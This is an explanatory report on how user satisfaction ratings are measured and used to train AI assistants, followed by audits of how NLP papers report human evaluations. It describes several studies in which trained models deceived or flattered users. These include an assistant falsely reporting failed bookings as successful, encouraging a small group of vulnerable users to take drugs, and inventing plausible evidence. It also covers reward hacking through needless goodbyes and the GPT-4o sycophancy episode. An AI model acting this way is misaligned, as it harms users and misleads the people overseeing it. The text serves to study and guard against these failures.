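| Balepur and colleagues | Users | No better than always guessing "liked" |

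The results are on different scales, but the models matched outsiders' judgments of satisfaction well and users' own judgments poorly. The most likely reason is that a model judge and an outside reader both work from the transcript, without access to what the user wanted, how much they already knew or whether the code ran. They can therefore agree and both be wrong about the user. Suppose annotators judge 75% of users correctly as satisfied or dissatisfied, and a model agrees with the annotators 87% of the time. The model could then correctly judge between 62% and 88% of users, depending on whether its disagreements with the annotators correct their mistakes or add new ones.

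Zhang and colleagues' scores also measured answer quality, because their scoring criteria came from a standard for rating replies, although the reviewers also considered signs of emotion in users' messages. A reviewer who knows tax law would rightly give Nadia's answer a low score for quality, and so might a good model judge, but that score would misrepresent her satisfaction, since she was pleased with the answer. Such a score may well be more useful to a developer than her rating, but it should be called answer quality. In the paper, students gave 112 conversations an overall satisfaction score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tended to score higher than the students did, and SPUR's scores were biased too. The judges in the software-agent study scored lower than users, so developers can't correct for these differences by adding or subtracting a single constant.

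The tasks also differed. Outsiders can judge code more easily than they can judge whether a profile describes someone's research, and a common complaint was that the profile overemphasized something true of only some of the person's papers. Balepur and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose by choosing, as one of the two liked outputs in each group, the one most similar in style to the disliked output.

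Despite this result, the judges may have had some ability to tell liked outputs from disliked ones. A judge that flags half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones is right two-thirds of the time, the same as one that always answers "liked", but its flags would still help a developer find problems. Some of the tests may also have been too small to detect a modest ability. With 50 examples, a judge would have to get 80% right to beat the two-thirds baseline at the usual significance threshold, and the researchers applied a stricter one.

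Newer models will probably interpret transcripts better, but they still won't have information that the user didn't write down. Cortana's classifiers did well partly because the researchers trained them on ratings from the people whose satisfaction they were predicting. A developer who uses estimated satisfaction should do the same, then test the estimates against fresh ratings from a random sample of users and compare the result with the score from always guessing the most common rating. The developer should repeat the test when the assistant changes, especially after using the estimates as a reward model to train it, because the new version will have learned to produce conversations that score well.

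## What happens when ratings are used to train the model

Collecting satisfaction ratings doesn't change an assistant until the developer trains on them. Training then makes the assistant more likely to produce whatever people rated highly, including answers they rated highly by mistake, such as Nadia's wrong tax figure.

### Comparisons and reactions

Annotators usually compare two answers to the same request, whereas users get only one answer and usually don't react to it. A reward model can learn from either kind of data, but each kind needs its own loss function. A loss function is a formula that gives a larger number the more wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss.

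For comparisons, the usual loss is:

pairwise loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^−(a − b)))

Here a is the score of the answer the annotator picked, and b is the score of the other one. The part inside the logarithm, known as the Bradley–Terry formula, is the predicted chance that the annotator would pick that answer. Suppose an annotator compares the answer Nadia got with one that first asks about private use, and the reward model currently scores them 1 and 0, which gives Nadia's answer a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator picks Nadia's answer, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator picks the other one. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores.

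For reactions, the reward model predicts the chance p that a user will react to a single answer:

binary loss = −ln(p) if the user reacts, and −ln(1 − p) if not

When p is 20%, the loss is 1.61 if the user clicks and 0.22 if they don't. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's chat characters, uses both formulas.

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything the answers have in common cancels out. The binary loss has no such cancellation, so if people who write "you're the best, thank you!" click on almost any reply, a reward model can predict clicks well by recognising grateful users while learning little about which replies are good.

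Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had picked it and 0 if not. The reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting annotators' choices than one trained on full pairs. But the test left out the hardest part of learning from ratings in a real product, where the request itself often gives a clue to the label. Because the researchers kept an answer at random, every request in their data was equally likely to come with a 1 or a 0.

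Annotators' comparisons are noisy too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which reply in each pair was more engaging. During training, a reward model's accuracy at predicting the choice of one randomly selected annotator stayed at about 59%, while its accuracy on pairs where all three had agreed rose from 67% to 71%.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, could press and hold a reply to add a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They included 100,000 hearted replies, far more than that rate would give, so that the model had enough to learn from. Replies without a heart counted as 0, even though many of the users who received them must have been satisfied.

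On new data, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time, but it could have done much of this by recognising grateful users. A stricter test used the replies that ten versions of the assistant gave to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave them hearts in A/B tests. Since the prompts were identical, the differences in score must have come from the replies. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it was mostly scoring tone.

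The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. In each training step, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and the chance that the reply would get a heart. The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, while the weight on hearts changed.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
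|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The figures for hearts come from an A/B test with real users. The 28% rise amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Most of the gain was in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

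Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because the pairwise loss used to train the helpfulness model depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the model's predictions the same but turn the 16% fall into one of about 2%. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is more informative. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it means that an annotator would pick the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, which is a real loss of helpfulness but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

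The clearest sign that the training had gone wrong was that the assistant began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. People often add a heart when a conversation has ended well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the reward model scored farewells highly. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

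Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. But the word "bye" can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If the additional goodbyes got hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the overall rate of hearts by about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone, which some users may have appreciated.

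The set-up made the goodbyes easy to learn. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so replies to the prompts for hearts got no helpfulness score that could penalize a needless farewell. Only a general penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

The published statistics probably understate the uncertainty. The company randomised users, but the analysis treated each of the million or more prompts per version as independent. If one enthusiastic user sends fifty prompts and gives ten hearts, those hearts are weaker evidence than ten hearts from ten people. For the moderate version, the interval runs from about +0.7% to +19%, and a standard error 8% larger would make it include zero. The aggressive version's result is much more secure, because its standard error would have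 to be about three times as large for the interval to include zero.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. New users had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week for each additional 10 percentage points of first-day replies they gave hearts. People who already like a product probably do both, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts brings people back. Even if it did, a 28% increase in hearts is only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

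### What Meta did next

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a more cautious use of reactions. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, and ended up using only two predictions based on them: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. These predictions helped select example replies for training. The researchers considered it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own replies.

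Comparisons by annotators didn't prevent overfitting. The reward model built on user conversations scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a second reward model, built on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, usage of the characters fell by 2.9%, while the share of people using them hardly changed. The model had also started to overuse emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning of overfitting.

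Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use over a week. But Meta had set out to increase use, and its annotators were judging which reply was more engaging. Replacing users with annotators doesn't help if the annotators are asked a poor question.

Another follow-up, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several periods instead of one reaction, and a developer can count each for or against a reply. If heart reactions are the only measure, a reply that says goodbye too early looks like a success. A model that also predicted whether the user would write again might reveal the problem.

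### More convincing, but no more correct

Training on heart ratings mostly changed the assistant's manner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether training could make wrong answers harder to recognise. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training on a reward model built from people's judgements.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results, without telling them which came from the trained model. The readers had three minutes per answer, the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

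| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

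People approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. In the first row, readers given the trained model's answers did worse than chance.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code than on the original's and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

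Wen and colleagues used no human ratings in the programming reward. They had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other (0.59 against 0.63), so it is a reasonable stand-in for human ratings. When they trained the model on true correctness instead, it gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was therefore the likely cause of the misleading answers.

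These models were small and are now old, and current ones would get more of the questions right. The time limits also matter, because three minutes isn't enough to read a passage of several thousand words closely. But a user who clicks a rating within seconds, as Nadia did, checks even less.

### Rating after the consequences

One possible remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that doesn't require waiting. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the assistant.

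Liang and colleagues' main example is a shopping assistant. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which of three televisions have it. They trained one version of the assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the simulated purchase. A language model played the customer and supplied all the training ratings. The version trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the other version admitted that none had it.

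The researchers then tried both on 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after finding out whether the product met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

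A benefit of −1 means the customer bought something unsuitable, 0 means they bought nothing, and 1 means they bought the cheapest suitable product. The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a company with only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between an assistant that served people and one that misled them.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can remove the incentive to mislead even if they are inaccurate. An assistant that learns from immediate ratings gains by making the customer too optimistic. If the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, optimistic claims no longer help. But the simulation can still leave out facts that the assistant missed. If neither accounted for Nadia's private use of her laptop, the simulated tax office would accept her form and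 she would give another good rating.

The shopping task is also unusually simple. Participants chose from a few prepared questions instead of chatting freely. The customer states a requirement, and the product either meets it or doesn't. Advice about a career or a quarrel can't be checked this way, and simulating the next five years to see how it turned out would involve a lot of guesswork.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

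Ratings can also be a poor guide because a few users reward things that most would reject. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models in rounds. In each round, a model talked to simulated users and learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. If users gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged them to give in, it learned to do so.

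The most important result came when only 2% of the users in the second setting rewarded encouragement. The model still learned to encourage them while giving the others sensible advice, because matching the advice to each group gets the most approval. For example, if users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time to the kind of advice they like and 20% of the time to the other kind, sensible advice for everyone would get 88.6% thumbs-up, encouragement for everyone would get 21.4%, and giving each group the kind it likes would get 90%. An A/B test comparing this last approach with sensible advice for everyone would show a small improvement in satisfaction, which would come from the users the assistant was harming.

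Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect this behaviour. With the 2% group, the trained model scored about the same as the original because the test questions didn't resemble messages from the users it had learned to single out. Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but this did little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

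All the users in the study were language models, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The profiles of these exploitable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent, although the effect persisted without that hint. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how many real users are like this or how easily an assistant could recognise them. It does show that a small group can shape what a model learns, provided the model can distinguish its members from other users.

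Users' reactions should be treated more carefully than annotators' comparisons, partly because an assistant can learn more about a user. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A user may have spent an hour telling it about their own weaknesses, which it could then exploit too.

### A preference model that was indifferent

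These experiments deliberately used a flawed training target. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations included a test of a more ordinary target. Sharma and colleagues had found that users gave more thumbs-up than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. They then tested whether a standard preference model (also called a reward model), which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would also favour answers that could do this.

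The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Another Claude model labelled the answers that could undermine the user's own judgement, such as one that decides a moral question for them. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the best of N answers, a method called best-of-N sampling, and increased N. If the preference model tended to score the labelled answers higher, they should have become more common among its picks as N grew.

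Preference training made this behaviour neither much more nor much less common. Reassuringly, the preference model didn't favour it the way the thumbs ratings seemed to. But the model didn't discourage it either, so a developer who wants less of this behaviour can't count on ordinary preference training to remove it.

The test has limits. The researchers picked prompts that were especially likely to draw out harmful answers. The labels were also noisy: some nearly identical answers got different labels, which would make a real preference harder to detect. And choosing from 32 answers is weaker optimization than a full training run, which can produce answers the original model would almost never have written.

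Developers now also have language models judge answers against written rules, which avoids relying on people's clicks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that this can produce sycophancy too. If the rules describe being supportive as validating users and avoiding conflict, training can amplify that into agreement. The paper makes this claim only about rules of this kind, not about all automated feedback.

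### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and approved the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes the internal decision, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

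OpenAI had prepared many candidate versions of the model. The one it released, which staff called HH, combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent information and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did well on the company's standard tests. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

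Before a release, staff also try the model themselves in what they call a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH seemed off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the *Times* that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI describes milder concerns, saying that some testers found the behaviour slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts.

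Complaints began at once. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions the model gets before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the March version, known internally as GG.

The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may be no more typical than people who click thumbs, so they don't prove that most users disliked HH. The average user may have liked it, as the A/B tests indicated, but the tests couldn't show whether liking it was good for people. Thumbs were also one of the measures in those tests, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal it had used to train it.

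OpenAI could establish much of this from its own records, including what went into the update, what the tests found and why the company released it. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". It suggests that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI says that memory sometimes added to the effect, but that it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

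OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The *Times* is more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found the cause, which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. To confirm that, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and compare the two versions, and neither of its statements reports such a comparison.

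The thumbs ratings may not fully explain the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the *Times* reports that these included GG. A signal introduced in April can't explain how a March version behaved. OpenAI may already have used thumbs in another way, since its first statement describes them as part of how it teaches its models. Either way, the problem remained after HH was removed.

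OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it was better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October, OpenAI announced that people could soon choose a friendlier personality.

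OpenAI was still under pressure to please users. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Even if a company tests for sycophancy, it can still use how often people return to choose among the versions that pass.

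### The case for training on user feedback

Refusing to learn from users would still be a mistake, because annotators follow the developer's guidelines and judge requests that aren't their own. Han and colleagues argue that training on annotators' judgments optimises for what researchers think people want. In their study, users' heart reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, where an outsider is least able to tell what would help. An annotator can check the grammar of a condolence letter, for example, but not whether it sounds like the sender.

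Annotators' data can also contain errors that only show up in real use. Meta's chat characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model was biased towards those English replies. The team found the failures by looking at users' conversations rather than by counting thumbs ratings, then collected new comparisons and cut the error rate from 75% to 1.5%. Wen and colleagues' results also show that annotators alone are not a safe alternative to user ratings.

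The strongest argument for training on user feedback is that it doesn't have to be the only objective. Meta's moderate version lost little helpfulness, although its gain in hearts is uncertain and its safety violations rose as much as the aggressive version's. In a weighted mixture, however, enough charm can make up for a worse answer. Suppose the total score is 0.7 times helpfulness plus 0.3 times charm. A reply that scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for charm gets 1.05, but a less helpful reply that scores 1.2 and 1 gets 1.14 and wins. A minimum helpfulness score of 1.4, the kind of constraint Han and colleagues propose, would exclude the second reply. This only works if the helpfulness score is accurate, and that score may come from annotators who can't spot a reply's errors either.

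Developers can also use ratings without training on them directly. Meta's heart predictor was good at forecasting how users would react to new versions that hadn't been trained to score well on it. A team that kept it out of training could use it to spot updates likely to annoy people before releasing them. Developers can send answers that got a thumbs-down to annotators with the time and knowledge to work out what went wrong, then train on the annotators' corrected answers. That wouldn't have caught the error in Nadia's case, since she clicked thumbs-up. To find errors like that one, a developer would have to send experts some of the popular answers too.

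## What research papers leave out about their human ratings

Researchers who use human ratings to test or train a model often don't fully report how they collected the ratings. Several teams have audited papers on language technology for missing details and found that some papers omit even the question the raters answered.

### An audit of 284 papers

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit. The team started with 9,172 papers from the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They used keyword searches and language models to narrow these to 1,891 papers in which people had judged longer texts written by a model, such as summaries, stories or replies in a conversation. Five coders then read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and checked each against 20 criteria.

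| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Quality rated, such as relevance | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about the raters' backgrounds | 71% |
| Reason for choosing the qualities | 52% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| How far raters agreed | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| How the researchers settled disagreements | 31% |
| Pay | 29% |
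| Rating screen, as code or a picture | 28% |
| Earlier work that supports the choice of qualities | 26% |
| Steps to ensure good ratings, such as training | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Number of texts used to calculate agreement | 17% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Removal of poor ratings | 6% |
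| Power analysis | 0% |

The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria. Only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Some criteria don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to meet 15 or 16.

A power analysis, done before a study, calculates how many ratings are needed for a good chance of detecting a difference. The last rows of the table matter because most of these studies are small. The median study that reported its numbers had three raters and 170 texts. Suppose raters compare two models on 170 requests and prefer the first model's answer 55% of the time. The margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the raters may have no real preference. Fewer than one paper in ten reported a figure like this.

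The coders gave credit for any mention of an item, however vague. A paper that described its raters only as "students" got credit for reporting their backgrounds. The table therefore overstates how much readers can learn from these papers.

The coders also marked an item as missing when the researchers had nothing to report, for example because they removed no ratings or had only one rater and so couldn't calculate agreement. The median of 7 therefore doesn't prove that a typical paper withheld 13 facts. Some of the low figures, especially those for power analysis and removing poor ratings, probably reflect how researchers work more than what they leave out.

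In a test on five papers, three of the coders matched the lead authors' agreed answers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions. A 19% error rate would affect about four criteria per paper. Even if every error were a reported criterion marked as missing, the median number reported would rise only to about 11.

The audit covers human evaluation of long text in general, and user satisfaction is only a small part of that. Most of the raters were annotators, not users, and surveys of a product's users may be better or worse documented. But to interpret a satisfaction score, a reader would also need many of the missing details, such as who the raters were and what instructions they had.

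Half of the 284 papers also had a language model judge the texts. Some researchers use human ratings to check whether the model's judgements can be trusted. Mei and colleagues found no obvious sign that the papers using a model described their human ratings any better than the others did, so readers often can't tell how good a check those ratings provide.

### One name for several qualities

Nearly all of the recent papers named the quality they rated, but readers can't tell from a name alone what raters were judging. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 on systems that generate text. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. For 98 of these evaluations, the papers didn't name the quality, for 279 they didn't define it, and for 311 they didn't include the question or prompt that raters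 saw.

Howcroft and colleagues then used whatever information they could find to work out what each evaluation had measured. The papers used 204 names for what appeared to be 71 qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, including being grammatical, being readable, sounding human and several combinations of these. "Usability" could mean clarity, overall quality, usefulness for a task or user satisfaction. Someone comparing two systems' usability scores could therefore be comparing how clear one was with how much people liked the other.

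These counts are rough, because the coders often disagreed about what a paper had measured. In their last test, they scored only 0.12 to 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha for this question. They then revised their instructions but didn't report another test. The disagreement supports their main complaint, because nine specialists spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper and still couldn't reliably tell what the raters had judged.

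Reporting has improved since then. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a set of papers that people had also coded, the model matched the coders' agreed answers about as well as the coders matched each other. The average share of relevant details that papers reported rose over the period, but it was consistently lower when people were evaluating a model than when they were building a dataset.

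Some of their figures are very different from those of Mei and colleagues. They found that researchers described recruitment in 90% of tasks, whereas Mei and colleagues found it in 35% of papers. The first figure counts any recruitment strategy, such as using crowdworkers, and the second counts only papers that identified a platform. Their figure for guidelines is the lower of the two. Researchers released guidelines for 34% of tasks, while 52% of the papers Mei and colleagues audited gave at least some account of them. An audit's results depend on its definition of each item, so the definitions are worth checking before quoting a percentage.

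### Repeating a published evaluation

Elangovan and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of human evaluations in language research are described well enough for another team to repeat them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Belz and many co-authors that describes an attempt to find evaluations worth repeating. Its title begins with the obstacles: "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

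Belz also helps to run ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories repeat published evaluations. For *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), Loakman and Lin repeated part of a 2020 fact-checking study by Atanasova and colleagues, in which three raters ranked three explanations of why a claim was true or false. One explanation came from a person, one from a model trained only to explain, and one from a model trained both to explain and to judge the claim. Loakman and Lin repeated the ranking for "coverage", meaning whether an explanation contained the important points.

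The published paper was not enough to work from, so the organisers contacted the original authors, who supplied clarifications and their raw data. Some raters had judged about 80 claims and others only 39, and some answers were missing. Loakman and Lin then paid three PhD students £15 each to rank explanations for 40 of the claims.

| Explanation | Average rank in the original (1 is best) | Average rank in the repeat |
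|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Model trained to explain and judge | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.89 | 2.03 |

The order was the same both times, so the main conclusion held, but the details were less stable. One of the new raters preferred the better model's explanations to the human ones, which none of the original raters had done. The average ranks of individual explanations correlated at about 0.53 between the two studies. Loakman and Lin call this strong, but one panel's ranks account for less than a third of the variation in the other's. Agreement within each panel was low too, at 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the repeat. Small panels can apparently identify the better model while disagreeing a lot about particular answers.

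This is one result for one quality, from six raters in all, so it can't show how often such conclusions hold. The study was also easier to repeat than most, because its researchers had kept their data and answered questions. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes similar help from the researchers behind a machine translation study. Studies are hard to include in such a project if the researchers have lost the data or don't reply, and those studies may be the ones whose results are least likely to hold.

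Better reporting wouldn't make every result repeatable. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of the field, attributes poor repeatability partly to past reporting standards and partly to the difficulty of quantifying text quality. Two careful panels can disagree because their tastes differ. But if a paper omits the instructions given to raters, readers can't tell whether the panels differed in taste or were doing different tasks.

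### Questionnaires in human–computer interaction

Researchers in human–computer interaction, who study how people use software, rely on questionnaires much more than language researchers do. There is less evidence on how well they report these questionnaires. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers on systems that people use through a language model, 21 from human–computer interaction and 18 from language technology.

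Only one of the 39 papers reported Cronbach's alpha or a similar check, though some of the others had no questionnaire to check. More worryingly, of the 25 papers that measured in numbers how well a system worked in use, eight reported only users' ratings, with no record of what users did or achieved.

The studies were also small. Only five of the 39 had more than 30 participants. If 30 people rate a system on a five-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the average has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. Many of the differences between assistants reported earlier are smaller than that.

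Of the 21 human–computer interaction papers, 20 tested the system on something close to its real purpose, compared with 10 of the 18 language-technology papers. Some of the human–computer interaction papers also used established questionnaires such as SUS, whose questions readers can look up. Ma and colleagues didn't count how many papers printed the wording of questions written for a single study, so we don't know how often papers leave it out.

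### Why the details go missing

Conference page limits can't be the main reason papers leave out details of their human ratings. Mei and colleagues accept that a full description takes up space, but two-thirds of the papers they read already put some or all of the details in an appendix, where space is rarely short. They also show that the essentials need little room, with a sample paragraph of about 160 words describing their own coding.

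That paragraph wrongly gives the coders' agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, while the methods section gives 81%. Even a careful team writing about good reporting can get a figure wrong, so someone also needs to check the description once it is filled in.

Authors who submit a paper to an ACL conference have had to complete a "Responsible NLP" checklist since 2022, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a similar one. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* that both include questions about the instructions and pay given to human participants. Yet only about half of the papers in the 2024–2025 audit contained guidelines, and 29% mentioned pay. Some teams did the rating themselves and had no pay to report, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. According to Mei and colleagues, authors complete the checklists without outside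 validation, and reviewers rarely audit the answers.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved when ACL introduced its checklist. Reporting had improved each year from 2018 to 2021. There was a modest step up in 2022 and then slower improvement than before, so they found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect. The checklist may still have helped. NeurIPS had introduced its own in 2021, which could already have made authors more careful, and nobody knows how reporting would have changed without either checklist.

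The ACL and NeurIPS checklists also have no item on construct validity, the most important question about a satisfaction score, so a researcher could complete both honestly without defining "satisfied". Dhar and colleagues compared the checklists with 22 common concerns about evaluation and found that the ACL list covers eight and the NeurIPS list six.

Researchers may think that such an everyday word needs no definition, but the evidence for this is indirect. More than half of the evaluations that Howcroft and colleagues examined did not define the quality rated, and about half of the more recent papers gave no reason for choosing theirs. These counts would be the same if researchers had careful definitions but left them out of their papers. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking the researchers, which none of these audits did.

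Papers also seem to face little penalty for leaving details out. All 284 had passed peer review, including the many that met seven criteria or fewer, so a paper can omit most of the list and still get published. Reviewers may still have marked some of these papers down for their omissions, and may have rejected others that the audit couldn't include.

Authors seldom raise the problem. Only 18% of the audited papers discussed any limitation of their human evaluation. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that language researchers admit to, reports a prevalence of 1.13% for barriers to repeating a study, such as missing documentation or incomplete code. Researchers mentioned flaws in the evaluation itself, such as a lack of fair comparisons, about five times as often.

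### Three templates

Several groups have designed forms to make reporting easier. Shimorina and Belz (2021) introduced the most thorough one for human ratings, the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS). In the first version, researchers complete a separate sheet for each experiment, with sections on the paper, the system, the raters and the texts they saw, the qualities rated, and ethics. Belz and Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025.

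Many of the questions have a fixed list of answers to choose from, which makes studies easier to compare. For example, researchers must state how they chose the texts to be rated. They can tick "random" only if a script picked the texts with a random number generator, so taking every tenth text doesn't count. Other questions cover statistical power, whether the researchers already knew the raters, how they found them and what training they gave them.

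SPHERE, the form that Ma and colleagues propose, is much shorter, with five questions: what the researchers evaluated, how, with whom, over what period, and how they checked the evaluation itself. Their example describes a test of AngleKindling, a tool for journalists. Twelve professional journalists used it for up to an hour, received $30 and rated its helpfulness. They also tried a rival tool, and the researchers varied which tool came first.

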